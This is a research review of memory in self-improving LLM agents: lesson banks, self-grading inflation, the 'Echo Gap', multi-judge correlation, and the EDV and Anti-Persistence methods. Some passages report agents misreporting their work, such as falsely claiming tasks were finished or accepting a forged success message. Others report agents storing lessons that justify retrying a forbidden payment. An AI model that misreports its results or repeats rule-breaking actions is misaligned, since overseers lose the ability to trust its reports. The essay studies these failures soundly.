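In Nakayashiki's worlds, the tool really had failed. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model looks for failures and there are none. It studies the harness, the set of prompts, parsers and checks around an agent. Some systems have a model read the agent's past runs and propose changes to its harness.

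The test used a small board game. A model read records of 12 games and chose which of four guards to add. One guard, against a "special-rule violation", targeted illegal castling, which could not occur in the game. In the main test, every move in the records was legal and labeled as legal. Five models did 60 runs in total for each set of records.

When the legal games had no notable features, no run added the special-rule guard. When some of the games happened to contain a repeated square, 15 of the 60 runs added it. The stated reason was that repeating a position probably broke a rule, as it can in some real board games, but this game had no such rule. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 false alarms, and two models had none. When the records contained an illegal castling move, all 60 runs added the guard, so the models could detect a real violation.

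Wang and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. Other patterns that were just as regular but resembled no familiar rule, such as moves along a shared column, produced no false guards in 180 runs. Stating that the list of rules was complete reduced the count from 15 to zero. Replacing the original instruction, which had told the model that it was looking at failing games, with a neutral one had the same effect. This last result is more direct evidence than Nakayashiki's that an instruction can lead a model to find fault where there is none, although zero in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

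Neutral wording did not always prevent the useless guard once the proposals became part of a loop. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds in which the system kept any guard that didn't lower the score and never removed one. The useless guard blocked nothing, so it could never lower the score. The instruction no longer mentioned failures, and the score, already perfect, was visible to the model. By the fourth round, 11 of the 60 runs had the useless guard. One model that had never added it in the single-round tests did so in 5 of its 12 runs.

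A stricter rule, which kept only changes that raised the score, rejected the guard when a model proposed it alone. But on records with some real failures, 2 of 60 runs kept the guard because it was bundled with useful fixes. Another rule required the model to cite a game with a confirmed failure that the new guard would prevent. Under that rule, no run kept the useless guard, and all 60 still adopted the real fixes. The rule depends on a program that can tell with certainty whether a failure occurred, which the game had but an agent that grades its own work lacks.

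## Lessons that endorse the agent's own mistakes

An agent that grades its own work has to decide what went wrong in a job. If it decides wrongly, it may write a lesson that recommends repeating the mistake.

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap. In their example, a task's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Any agent that follows this advice will attempt the forbidden payment again.

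Zhu and colleagues count a lesson as a trap only if the task's rules or feedback show that the agent did something wrong during the job and the stored lesson recommends or justifies that action. "The system rejected the certificate" would be an accurate record of a failure, and "pay for changes with a credit card" would correct the mistake, so neither is a trap. The definition also excludes errors that a model introduces only when it writes the lesson. It excludes the lessons that misled readers in Nakayashiki's experiment too, because the agent there had picked the better tool and made no mistake.

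*Honest Lying* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents built like Reflexion, which retry a task with notes on their earlier attempts. The agents wrote confident but false accounts of the task and kept using them even when the task contradicted them. On ALFWorld, agents that repeated their earlier reflections more often also needed more attempts (correlation 0.81). This doesn't show that repetition caused the extra attempts, since a hard task gives an agent more failures to write about. Runs without the memory are better evidence, because in some environments the agent could solve the task without its notes but did worse with them.

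### Four runs, one writer and two reviewers

Zhu and colleagues propose a method called Execute-Distill-Verify, or EDV, in which no model writes the lessons about its own runs. Two different models each do the same task twice from the start, without seeing each other's work. A third model reads all four trajectories along with the task's rules, the tool definitions and the feedback from the environment. It picks the strongest run, judging first by compliance with the rules, then by accuracy, then by efficiency. It then compares that run with the others, writes candidate lessons and specifies when each one applies.

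The two models that did the task then separately review every candidate lesson, using the same evidence. They can reject a lesson for being wrong, unsupported, too general or redundant, and the system stores it only if both approve. The models never receive reference answers or true verdicts. Once the bank is complete, it stays fixed, and a single model uses it to do tasks.

An agent that sees only its own rejected payment might well blame the order of the steps. If another model paid by credit card and succeeded, the writer can see that the certificate was the problem. Comparing runs should also help with chance failures. If a tool works 84% of the time, about half of all sets of four independent runs will include a failure, but in fewer than one set in a thousand will all four runs fail. Runs made during the same outage aren't independent, however, so the models could agree on a false cause.

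The reviewers read the evidence but don't rerun the task with the lesson in the prompt, which would test more directly whether the lesson helps.

### How many bad lessons got through

To measure the trap, Zhu and colleagues collected the lessons that four methods had stored from the same retail tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service jobs with company rules. Each task had at least one failed run. Three people judged each lesson against the evidence without knowing which method had produced it, and the majority vote decided whether it counted as a trap.

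| Method | How it writes lessons | Trapped lessons | Correctness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-reflection | The agent reviews its own single run | 22% | 3.5 |
| ReasoningBank | As above, with a self-grade of success or failure | 16% | 3.8 |
| ReasoningBank, four runs | One model compares four of its own runs | 11% | 4.0 |
| EDV | Four runs by two models, a separate writer, two reviewers | 5% | 4.5 |

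Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons behind each percentage. If there were 100 per method, the difference between 11% and 5% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The difference between 22% and 5% would be too large to be due to chance. The percentages are also probably higher than they would be for a whole memory bank, because tasks without a failed run give the agent fewer mistakes to endorse.

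EDV differs from the four-run version of ReasoningBank in several ways, including its use of three models instead of one to build the bank. To test the review alone, Zhu and colleagues applied different selection rules to a fixed pool of candidate lessons, which people had labelled as correct or incorrect. One rule stored lessons at random but kept as many from each task as EDV did, so a smaller memory couldn't explain the difference.

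| Selection rule | Stored lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Incorrect lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number stored | 80.0% | 68% | 32% |
| One reviewer | 90.0% to 91.7% | 88% to 90% | 60% to 68% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

These rates imply that about 80 of every 100 candidate lessons were correct. The unanimous rule stored 68 of the 100, of which roughly two were wrong, whereas choosing 68 at random would have stored about 14 wrong ones. The rule also excluded 14 correct lessons, nearly half of everything the reviewers rejected. Adding a second reviewer helped because the two tended to miss different errors. Individually, they approved 40% and 32% of the incorrect lessons, but both approved the same incorrect lesson only 12% of the time, about the rate expected if they erred independently.

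A wrong lesson does harm only if it changes what an agent does. Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly on held-out retail tasks where the agent's ordinary search returned a lesson that people had confirmed as a trap. They compared agents' behavior with the lesson unchanged, removed, and corrected. The correction fixed the false claim but didn't include the answer to the task. Agents repeated the error less often when the lesson was removed or corrected. This supports a causal effect of the lesson, but because they chose only tasks with a trap, it can't show how often that effect occurs in ordinary use.

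In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues added false but consistent lessons, such as wrong payment rules, to ReasoningBank's memory until these lessons made up 10% of it. Success on the retail tasks fell from 82.5% to 77.2%. In the same version, when a single agent checked its own lessons before storing them, its success rate went from 83.3% to 83.2%. A separate reviewer raised it to 84.5%.

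### Scores on tasks the agent had already done

For EDV's main scores, Zhu and colleagues built each bank of lessons from a set of tasks, then had a model do the same tasks again. Across the three areas of τ²-bench, the model succeeded on 86.6% of tasks with EDV's bank, 82.3% with ReasoningBank (four runs) and 76.4% without memory. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the lessons generalise.

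The same applies to Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark. Here its subsets, despite names such as "Cross-Task", don't separate the tasks used to build the memory from those used to test it. EDV completed 4.76% of the 252 Cross-Task tasks, and ReasoningBank with four runs completed 4.31%, a difference of about one task.

In a separate test on τ²-bench, Zhu and colleagues built the memory from one set of tasks and evaluated it on others in the same area. They report that the lessons transferred. This is better evidence than the main scores that the lessons are general, but the new tasks had the same rules and tools as the old ones.

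The earlier and current versions of the paper also differ on which system scored 86.6%. The earlier version reports that score for a system that chose among several models for each new task, while the current version reports it for a single model. In the earlier version, using one fixed model lowered success on the retail tasks from 88.6% to 86.6%. The current version reports 86.0% for ReasoningBank with four runs on those tasks, so much of EDV's advantage there could have come from choosing the model.

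### How an error can outlive its lesson

Reviewing a lesson before storing it matters more if a bad lesson can lead to others with the same error. Suppose an agent follows the advice to reorder the steps and retry the travel certificate. Its new trajectory contains several attempts to pay with the certificate, in different orders. A model that later summarises this trajectory may write a new lesson about the right order for certificate payments, even if it never sees the old lesson. If a developer then deletes the old lesson, the trajectory and the new lesson remain.

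Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction. They describe its risk with three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new lesson include a job done with a bad lesson in the prompt, α the chance that the new lesson is then also bad, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance of writing and storing a bad lesson with this history is

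q × α × η

If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and the system stores everything, the chance is 20%. A review that rejects 88% of bad lessons, as EDV's did in the fixed pool, would reduce it to 2.4%. The chance may be higher for EDV itself because, while it builds its memory, the models that do the tasks can retrieve lessons from earlier tasks, and the writer and reviewers see those lessons too. A bad lesson that had already passed review could therefore lead all of them to the same mistake.

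Wang and colleagues found only weak evidence of error reproduction in their own logs. They flagged a lesson if held-out success was at least five points lower when the agent retrieved it than when it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, on ALFWorld with the Llama-4-Scout model.

A lesson needed only three retrievals to be eligible for a flag. If the success rate is 60% with or without a lesson, three retrievals will produce at most one success 35% of the time, and that few successes is enough to flag the lesson even though it's harmless. An agent is also likely to retrieve a lesson and its descendant for similar tasks, so if those tasks are hard, both can be flagged even if no error passed between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish cause. They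 also lack the group counts needed to judge the size of the gaps.

### Keeping the record and discarding the guidance

Their remedy, called Anti-Persistence, keeps the trajectories and results but never stores a lesson. When a new job arrives, the system retrieves up to five similar trajectories. It can show them to the agent as they are, or have a model use them to write an action pattern, a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. For instance, if the job is to heat an egg and put it on a table, a model might read about earlier failures and write "do not heat an object unless you are holding it". The agent reads this guidance during the job, and the system deletes it afterwards.

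To choose among the four options, the system looks at up to ten similar past jobs and gives each option m a score:

score(m) = r̄(m) + 0.5 × √(ln N / nₘ)

Here r̄(m) is the option's average result on those jobs, with more weight on similar and recent ones and a small deduction for any extra model call. N is the number of jobs, and nₘ is how many of them used the option. The last term favours options with few trials. With ten jobs and four options, each average may come from only two or three results, so the choice is prone to noise. But the system also picks an option at random 10% of the time, so it keeps collecting results that could correct a mistaken preference.

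Wang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, on WebShop (online shopping) and on ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments), with three models. Each agent went through ten rounds. In every round it practised on 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted a fixed held-out set while its memory stayed unchanged. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark after the last round were:

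| What the agent keeps | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, agents with stored lessons did better on average than agents with no memory, but some did much worse. Llama-4-Scout completed 29.3% of the ALFWorld tasks without memory and 7.2% with ExpeL's rules. In seven of the nine combinations, agents also did worse with both lessons and trajectories than with trajectories alone. The lessons may have misled the agents or taken up prompt space that would have been better used for trajectories.

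In a narrower comparison, a model could write guidance for the current task, and the two versions of the system differed only in whether they deleted that guidance afterward or stored it for later.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance deleted | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
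| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is the paper's strongest evidence for deleting guidance. It doesn't show that reproducing errors caused the difference, since stored guidance could also do harm when the agent directly reused it in tasks it didn't fit.

Anti-Persistence's advantage over plain trajectory memory is less certain, at least on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it scored 54.0% there, compared with 50.7% for plain trajectory memory. When Wang and colleagues changed how many trajectories or past results the system retrieved, or how quickly it discounted old results, its score fell to between 44.7% and 50.0%, below plain trajectory memory in every case. If they chose the default settings using these held-out scores, that choice inflated the 54.0%. On ALFWorld, the same changes left the score between 86.0% and 92.0%, still above the 84.4% for plain trajectory memory.

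A milder alternative is to delete lessons that seem to perform badly. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoRefine, a system that scores lessons and removes the lowest-scoring fifth of the eligible ones every two rounds. It beat the memory of stored lessons in only one of six settings and did worse in four. The scores may be part of the reason, because AutoRefine credits a lesson with every success that occurs while the lesson is in the prompt, whether or not it helped. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the result doesn't rule out better ways of pruning.

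### Reviewing lessons or not storing them

No experiment has compared EDV and Anti-Persistence directly. The closest is a small test by Wang and colleagues on WebShop, in which Qwen3-Coder-Next did the tasks and GPT-5.5 assessed each new lesson before the system stored it. This filter raised the agent's success rate with lesson memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. Anti-Persistence, which stored no lessons, scored 56.0%, but fell to 44.0% when the researchers added the filtered lessons as a permanent extra layer. This suggests that even lessons that pass a review can do harm when an agent keeps them. However, the test used one benchmark with no measure of uncertainty, and its filter was a single model, without EDV's two reviewers.

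Deleting guidance also limits errors outside EDV's definition of the trap. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. These solutions contained no mistakes for a lesson to endorse. When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, its success rate on the same 19 puzzles fell to 52.6% after ten rounds. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, its success rate stayed at 100%.

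Since the model had solved all 19 puzzles beforehand, the starting score of 100% may have been partly luck. Comparing an early memory with a late one in a repeat on 33 puzzles avoids this problem. Averaged over ten runs, success fell from 55.1% after one pass of updates to 38.5% after ten passes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the rewriting, in which the model merged unrelated problems or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In another experiment, agents that could choose what to store mostly kept the raw records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons.

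An agent that doesn't store lessons loses the benefit of good ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of lessons, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 40% of the tasks with the correct lessons, 23% with none and 20% with the incorrect ones. Correct lessons therefore added about five completed tasks, while incorrect ones lost about one, so an agent that could reliably tell them apart would have good reason to keep the correct ones. Under Anti-Persistence, a model has to write the guidance again for each job and can get it wrong on any of them.

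The two methods also need different information. Anti-Persistence requires knowing which past jobs succeeded, both to choose a kind of guidance and to separate successes from failures before a model learns from them. The benchmarks supply those verdicts. An agent that graded itself could label a failed job a success and then write guidance that treats it as an example to follow. EDV builds its memory without true verdicts, so it suits tasks where they are missing, provided that the rules and feedback give the reviewers enough information to judge the work.

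Most of EDV's computation happens in advance. For each task it learns from, it needs four complete runs, a call to write the lessons and further calls to review them. After that, the agent only has to retrieve the lessons. Anti-Persistence adds at most one writing call to a job and averaged 9.3 model calls per task, against 9.5 for plain trajectory memory. I'd therefore start with stored trajectories and temporary guidance where jobs have reliable verdicts, and consider EDV where they don't or where many agents will reuse the same lessons.

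Raw trajectories become harder to manage as they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues favour keeping them for now, but expect that agents will eventually need to compress them. Retrieving more trajectories per job can also lower performance. On ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence with Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 96.0% with up to five trajectories per job and 91.3% with up to ten.

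## A memory bank graded by the agent itself

When nobody tells an agent whether its work was correct, it has to fill its memory bank using its own grades. These grades can err in the same direction on job after job. If they do, the agent becomes more certain of the same wrong estimate as the record grows.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose a lesson works half the time. When the agent grades its own work, it passes every success, but it also passes 60% of the failures, because a failed job often looks finished. Over 100 uses, it will pass about 50 real successes and 30 failures, so the lesson's recorded success rate settles at 80%.

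The standard error of that rate shrinks from about 13 points after 10 uses to 6 after 40 and 3 after 160. After 10 uses, the 95% range extends down to about 55%, close to the true rate of 50%. After 160 uses, it runs from 74% to 86%, which seems to rule out the true rate. The standard error accounts only for chance variation in which jobs came up, and assumes that every verdict is correct.

More generally, let u be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the grader passes, and ℓ the share of failures that it passes, known as its leniency. Then

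recorded rate = u × s + (1 − u) × ℓ

Someone who knew s and ℓ could calculate u from the recorded rate, provided that s and ℓ were the same for every lesson. But measuring them requires jobs with true verdicts, and a small error in either can cause a large error in u. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied a model that graded its own database queries and passed 90% of the right ones and 76% of the wrong ones. With that grader, a lesson that works half the time would have a recorded rate of 83%. A developer who estimated ℓ at 72% instead of 76% would calculate that the lesson works 61% of the time instead of 50%.

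This grader also hides most of the difference between good and bad lessons. A lesson that always fails would have a recorded success rate of 76%, and one that always works would have 90%. Detecting an improvement in the true success rate from 60% to 70% would take about 10,000 jobs with the lesson and 10,000 without. With correct verdicts, 350 of each would be enough.

Agents that work at a command line do somewhat better. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, rebuilt the first complete solution from each of ten agents' runs and compared the agent's own check with the official test results. On average, the agents accepted 90% of the right solutions and caught 61% of the wrong ones. Only 52% of the solutions they accepted were right, because most of the first solutions were wrong. If 80% had been right, the same error rates would have made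 about 90% of the accepted solutions right. An agent's approval of its own work is therefore least reliable on the jobs it usually fails, where it has the most to learn.

### The Echo Gap

Asadolahi and colleagues use the name Echo Gap for what happens when an agent stores inflated grades and then acts on them. For each stored job, let U be its true value (1 if right, 0 if wrong), r the self-grade, and n the number of times the agent reuses it. The memory's inflation is b = r − U. The Echo Gap has two conditions, both about wrong memories:

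E[b | U = 0] > 0

Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

The first means that the agent grades wrong memories above their true value on average, and the second means that it tends to reuse the most overrated ones more often.

Both conditions are easy to meet. With pass/fail grades, the first holds once the grader passes a single wrong answer. The second more or less follows if the agent retrieves memories with high grades first. The amount of inflation and its effect on later jobs matter more than whether a bank technically has an Echo Gap.

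In one experiment, models answered factual questions and graded their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 passed 41% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 54%. The true answers were checked differently for different models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. In one set of 300 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 144, of which only 15 were right. That means it passed at least 45% of its wrong answers in this set, so the 31% probably comes from a different sample. The model had answered very few questions correctly, so even moderately lenient grading filled the memory bank with errors.

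### How a high grade gives a wrong memory more influence

Asadolahi and colleagues define a memory's influence as its chance of retrieval multiplied by the weight the agent gives it. Their amplification theorem compares two memory banks. Right memories score 1 in both, but wrong memories score 0 in the first bank, where grading is perfect, and b in the second.

The retrieval channel operates when the agent prefers memories with high grades. The theorem makes the chance of retrieving a memory proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its stored grade and T is a temperature. The lower the temperature, the more strongly retrieval favours high grades. With W wrong and R right memories, inflation multiplies the agent's exposure to wrong ones by

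A = e^(b/T) × (W + R × e^(1/T)) / (W × e^(b/T) + R × e^(1/T))

A memory bank might hold 20 wrong memories and 80 right ones, with an inflation of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5. Each right memory has a weight of e², or 7.39. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong memory from 1 to e^1.6, or 4.95. The wrong memories' share of retrievals then rises about 4.4-fold, from 3.3% (20/611) to 14.4% (99/690).

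However, the comparison is with perfect grading, which a self-grading agent never had. If the agent ignored the grades and picked memories at random, each with equal chance, it would retrieve a wrong one 20% of the time. In this example, using even badly inflated grades helps it avoid some errors, because the wrong memories still score lower than the right ones.

Many agents retrieve memories by similarity, so the grade doesn't affect which ones they retrieve. The grade can still matter if the agent sees it in the prompt, which is the theorem's trust channel. If an agent gives approved memories twice the weight of rejected ones, wrongly approving a memory doubles its influence. If an agent has both channels, the two effects multiply, so the 4.4 in the example would become 8.8.

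To look for evidence of the trust channel, Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, their agent retrieved its four most similar past attempts, along with the grade it had given each one. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four was a wrong answer marked as right, and 61% when all four were. The pattern held within each of three difficulty levels. But similar questions are often hard for the same reason, such as a confusing database, so an agent that failed four of them would probably fail the fifth even without a memory. Comparing questions within three broad difficulty levels is unlikely to rule out that explanation.

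The claim that errors compound over time has weaker support. Asadolahi and colleagues built a model in which wrong memories cause new errors, some of which the grader then approves. It predicts that 45% of approved memories will eventually be wrong, close to the 42% they observed. Without this feedback, it predicts 28%. But the 28% assumes the agent's 32% error rate on questions with no misleading memories, and those questions were probably easier than average. Without memory, the agent got 47.6% of all questions wrong. With the same grader, about 43% of its approved answers would be wrong, so feedback isn't needed to explain the observed 42%.

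### When a second grader makes the same mistakes

A stronger grader helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. For the lesson that works half the time, suppose a second grader also passes every success and 60% of failures, and a job must now pass both. If the graders' errors are independent, 36% of failures pass both and the recorded success rate falls from 80% to 68%. If both graders pass the same failures, the rate stays at 80%.

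Asadolahi and colleagues state this as a requirement, the Error-Independence Assumption. A useful second grader must track the truth, and its errors must not correlate with the inflation in the stored grades. They tested several graders on Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers, using each one only to lower grades that looked too high. Before any correction, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22.

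| Second grader | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the inflation | Change from 0.22 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of all three | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

The larger models were more accurate than the smallest, but their errors also overlapped more with the original errors. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A model that has learned a false fact, or never learned the true one, can't correct its answer by rereading it, but it often can by looking the fact up.

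Part of the overlap comes from the measure itself. Both errors are differences from the same true value, so even two graders that decided by coin toss would show a positive correlation. In a bank where 5% of memories are right, that correlation would be about 0.16. The larger models' correlations are about twice that, so they probably did share some mistakes, though fewer than the table suggests.

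Asadolahi and colleagues call independence a necessary condition, but their own formula allows for partial overlap. Let β be the slope that relates the second grader's error to the existing inflation, and let v be the variance of the rest of its error, as a fraction of the variance of the inflation. When β is below 1, the best correction removes this share of the variance in inflation:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

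If v is 0.25, a grader with β = 0 removes 80% and one with β = 0.5 removes 50%. Correction stops helping only when β is 1 or higher. GPT-5.4's results fit this reading. Its errors correlated with the inflation, but it still improved the bank slightly, and the gain was positive in 94% of resamples of the data.

A grader can be the same model as the agent if it looks at different evidence. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 read the public rules for a set of tasks and wrote one to three graders, which then stayed fixed. After each job, the graders read both the transcript and the state of the database. If they marked the job as failed, the agent tried again, and the second attempt replaced the first only if it passed or scored clearly higher. On tasks from τ²-bench and AppWorld, the agent succeeded 89.5% of the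 time, compared with 81.7% for a plain agent, a gain of 7.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 15.1).

Most of that gain came from the second attempt. Without it, success fell by 7.8 points on average, with a drop in all five repeats. Removing the memory lowered success by 6.4 points on average but raised it in two of the repeats, so the experiment supports self-grading more for retries than for memory. Self-grades also aren't always lenient. In single runs, the graders passed only 6% of airline jobs and 37% of telecom jobs, although the agent had succeeded on most of them. Excess strictness does little harm when it leads only to a retry, but a memory bank that used those grades would record most of the agent's successes as failures.

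The same experiments included Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which an agent keeps a running playbook of advice. Without true verdicts, ACE scored 74.6% on τ²-bench, below the plain agent's 77.7%. The difference is about three tasks, too few to establish that the self-graded playbook did harm. On AppWorld, where the agent runs code and can see whether many of its steps worked, the methods scored about the same.

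Adding more judges usually brings less new information than their number suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one.

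Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. On a test of preferences between pairs of answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Errors overlapped less between leading and open-weight models than within either group, so a panel that mixes the two may be a better choice. The overlap also depends on the task. In Zhu and colleagues' test of lesson reviews, two different models that could both read the rules and feedback for each job seemed to err independently.

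### Correcting grades by running the query

Asadolahi and colleagues propose a correction called LUCID, which doesn't need a second model. After the agent writes a database query and grades it, a program flags the query if it crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. It also flags a query that returns nothing when the question expects an answer, or that searches for a name missing from the question, since the agent may have copied that name from an old memory. LUCID changes a flagged query's stored grade from right to wrong, but it never rewrites the answer or tries the question again.

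These checks miss many errors, because a query can run perfectly and return the wrong rows, but it matters more that the flags are usually right. Suppose lowering the grade of a wrong memory gains g and lowering the grade of a right one loses h. The correction then helps on average if the share of correct flags is above h/(g + h), which is 50% when g = h. On BIRD, about 90% of LUCID's flags were correct, although only about 46% of all memories were wrong.

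Each agent went through all 1,534 BIRD questions twice, in two different orders:

| Memory | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded, corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The agent scored 1.6 points higher with self-graded memory than with no memory, a gain of about 25 questions, even though over 40% of the memories it had marked as right were wrong. With LUCID, it scored another 2.9 points higher, or about 45 more questions. LUCID's advantage over self-grading was 1.9 points in one order (95% interval from 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (from 2.1 to 5.6). Only the stored grades differed between LUCID and self-grading, so this comparison is better evidence for the trust channel than the earlier link between misleading memories and errors.

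The experiment had no agent that saw the same memories without grades, so it isn't clear whether the original grades were useful at all. Two orders are also too few to show how much the gain would vary.

A similar check could work wherever a job leaves a result that a program can inspect, such as code that has to compile. The program must check the result itself, not just a message that reports success. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site and received a forged success response. It declared the job finished without checking the order's status.

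### Confidence in people and in agents

People can also grow more confident without becoming more accurate, even when nobody gives them false grades. In an experiment that the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1965, eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read about a real man's life in four stages. After each stage, they answered the same 25 questions about him and estimated how likely their answers were to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%.

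| Stage | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 46.0% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 27.8% |

Confidence rose by almost 20 points, while accuracy rose by less than two. The judges also changed fewer answers at each stage, which suggests that they fitted later details to an impression they had already formed. Oskamp used a single case with hard questions, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other judgments. His judges never learned whether they were right, whereas an agent that grades its own memory sees verdicts that seem to confirm its work.

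Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran a closely related experiment on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model worked on 499 programming tasks and estimated its chance of success after every step. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

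Learning their true results helped some models, but only partly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid programming contracts that they could accept or decline. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model would succeed on about half, and told it the true result of each one it attempted. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did become more selective and earned more.

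Models sometimes lose confidence partway through a job. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and asked separate sessions of the same models to estimate the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through. But it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop gave almost no warning of failure. When a session reviewed the finished work, the average estimate was back up to 61%.

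| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The models were also poor at telling good work from bad in their reviews. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the success higher about 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about 55% and Gemini 3 Pro about 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

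A more capable agent may also report fewer of its failures. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger one, which used Qwen3.7-Plus, solved 290 and never declared failure, though 64 of its 331 claims to have finished a task were wrong. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 and was wrong in 118 of its 214 claims to have finished, but it declared failure 142 times. A memory bank that relied on agents to report their own failures would therefore record none for the stronger agent.

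In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. But GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions fell by about 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Lowering every grade by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so an agent that retrieves its highest-graded memories would still choose the same ones. Claude Opus 4.5's predictions fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes. That would help demote wrong memories, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

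## Two memory methods run again, in new orders

An agent's memory could make it worse even if it learned the true result of every task instead of grading itself. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce re-tested Agent Workflow Memory, which writes routines from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank, which writes lessons from successes and failures. After each task, they used the benchmark's own scoring to tell the model that writes the memory whether the agent had passed. On WebArena, neither method produced a clear gain with the tasks in their usual order. With the tasks in random order, agents using either method did worse than an agent with no memory.

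GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories. Besides WebArena's 812 tasks, there were 910 from VisualWebArena, where the agent also has to interpret images, and 267 from SCUBA, which covers customer-management software. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times on every benchmark and did the same with the no-memory agent. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, they then repeated the memory runs in two shuffled orders. The average success rates were:

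| Benchmark and memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, none | 54.8% | not run | not run |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, none | 54.9% | not run | not run |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

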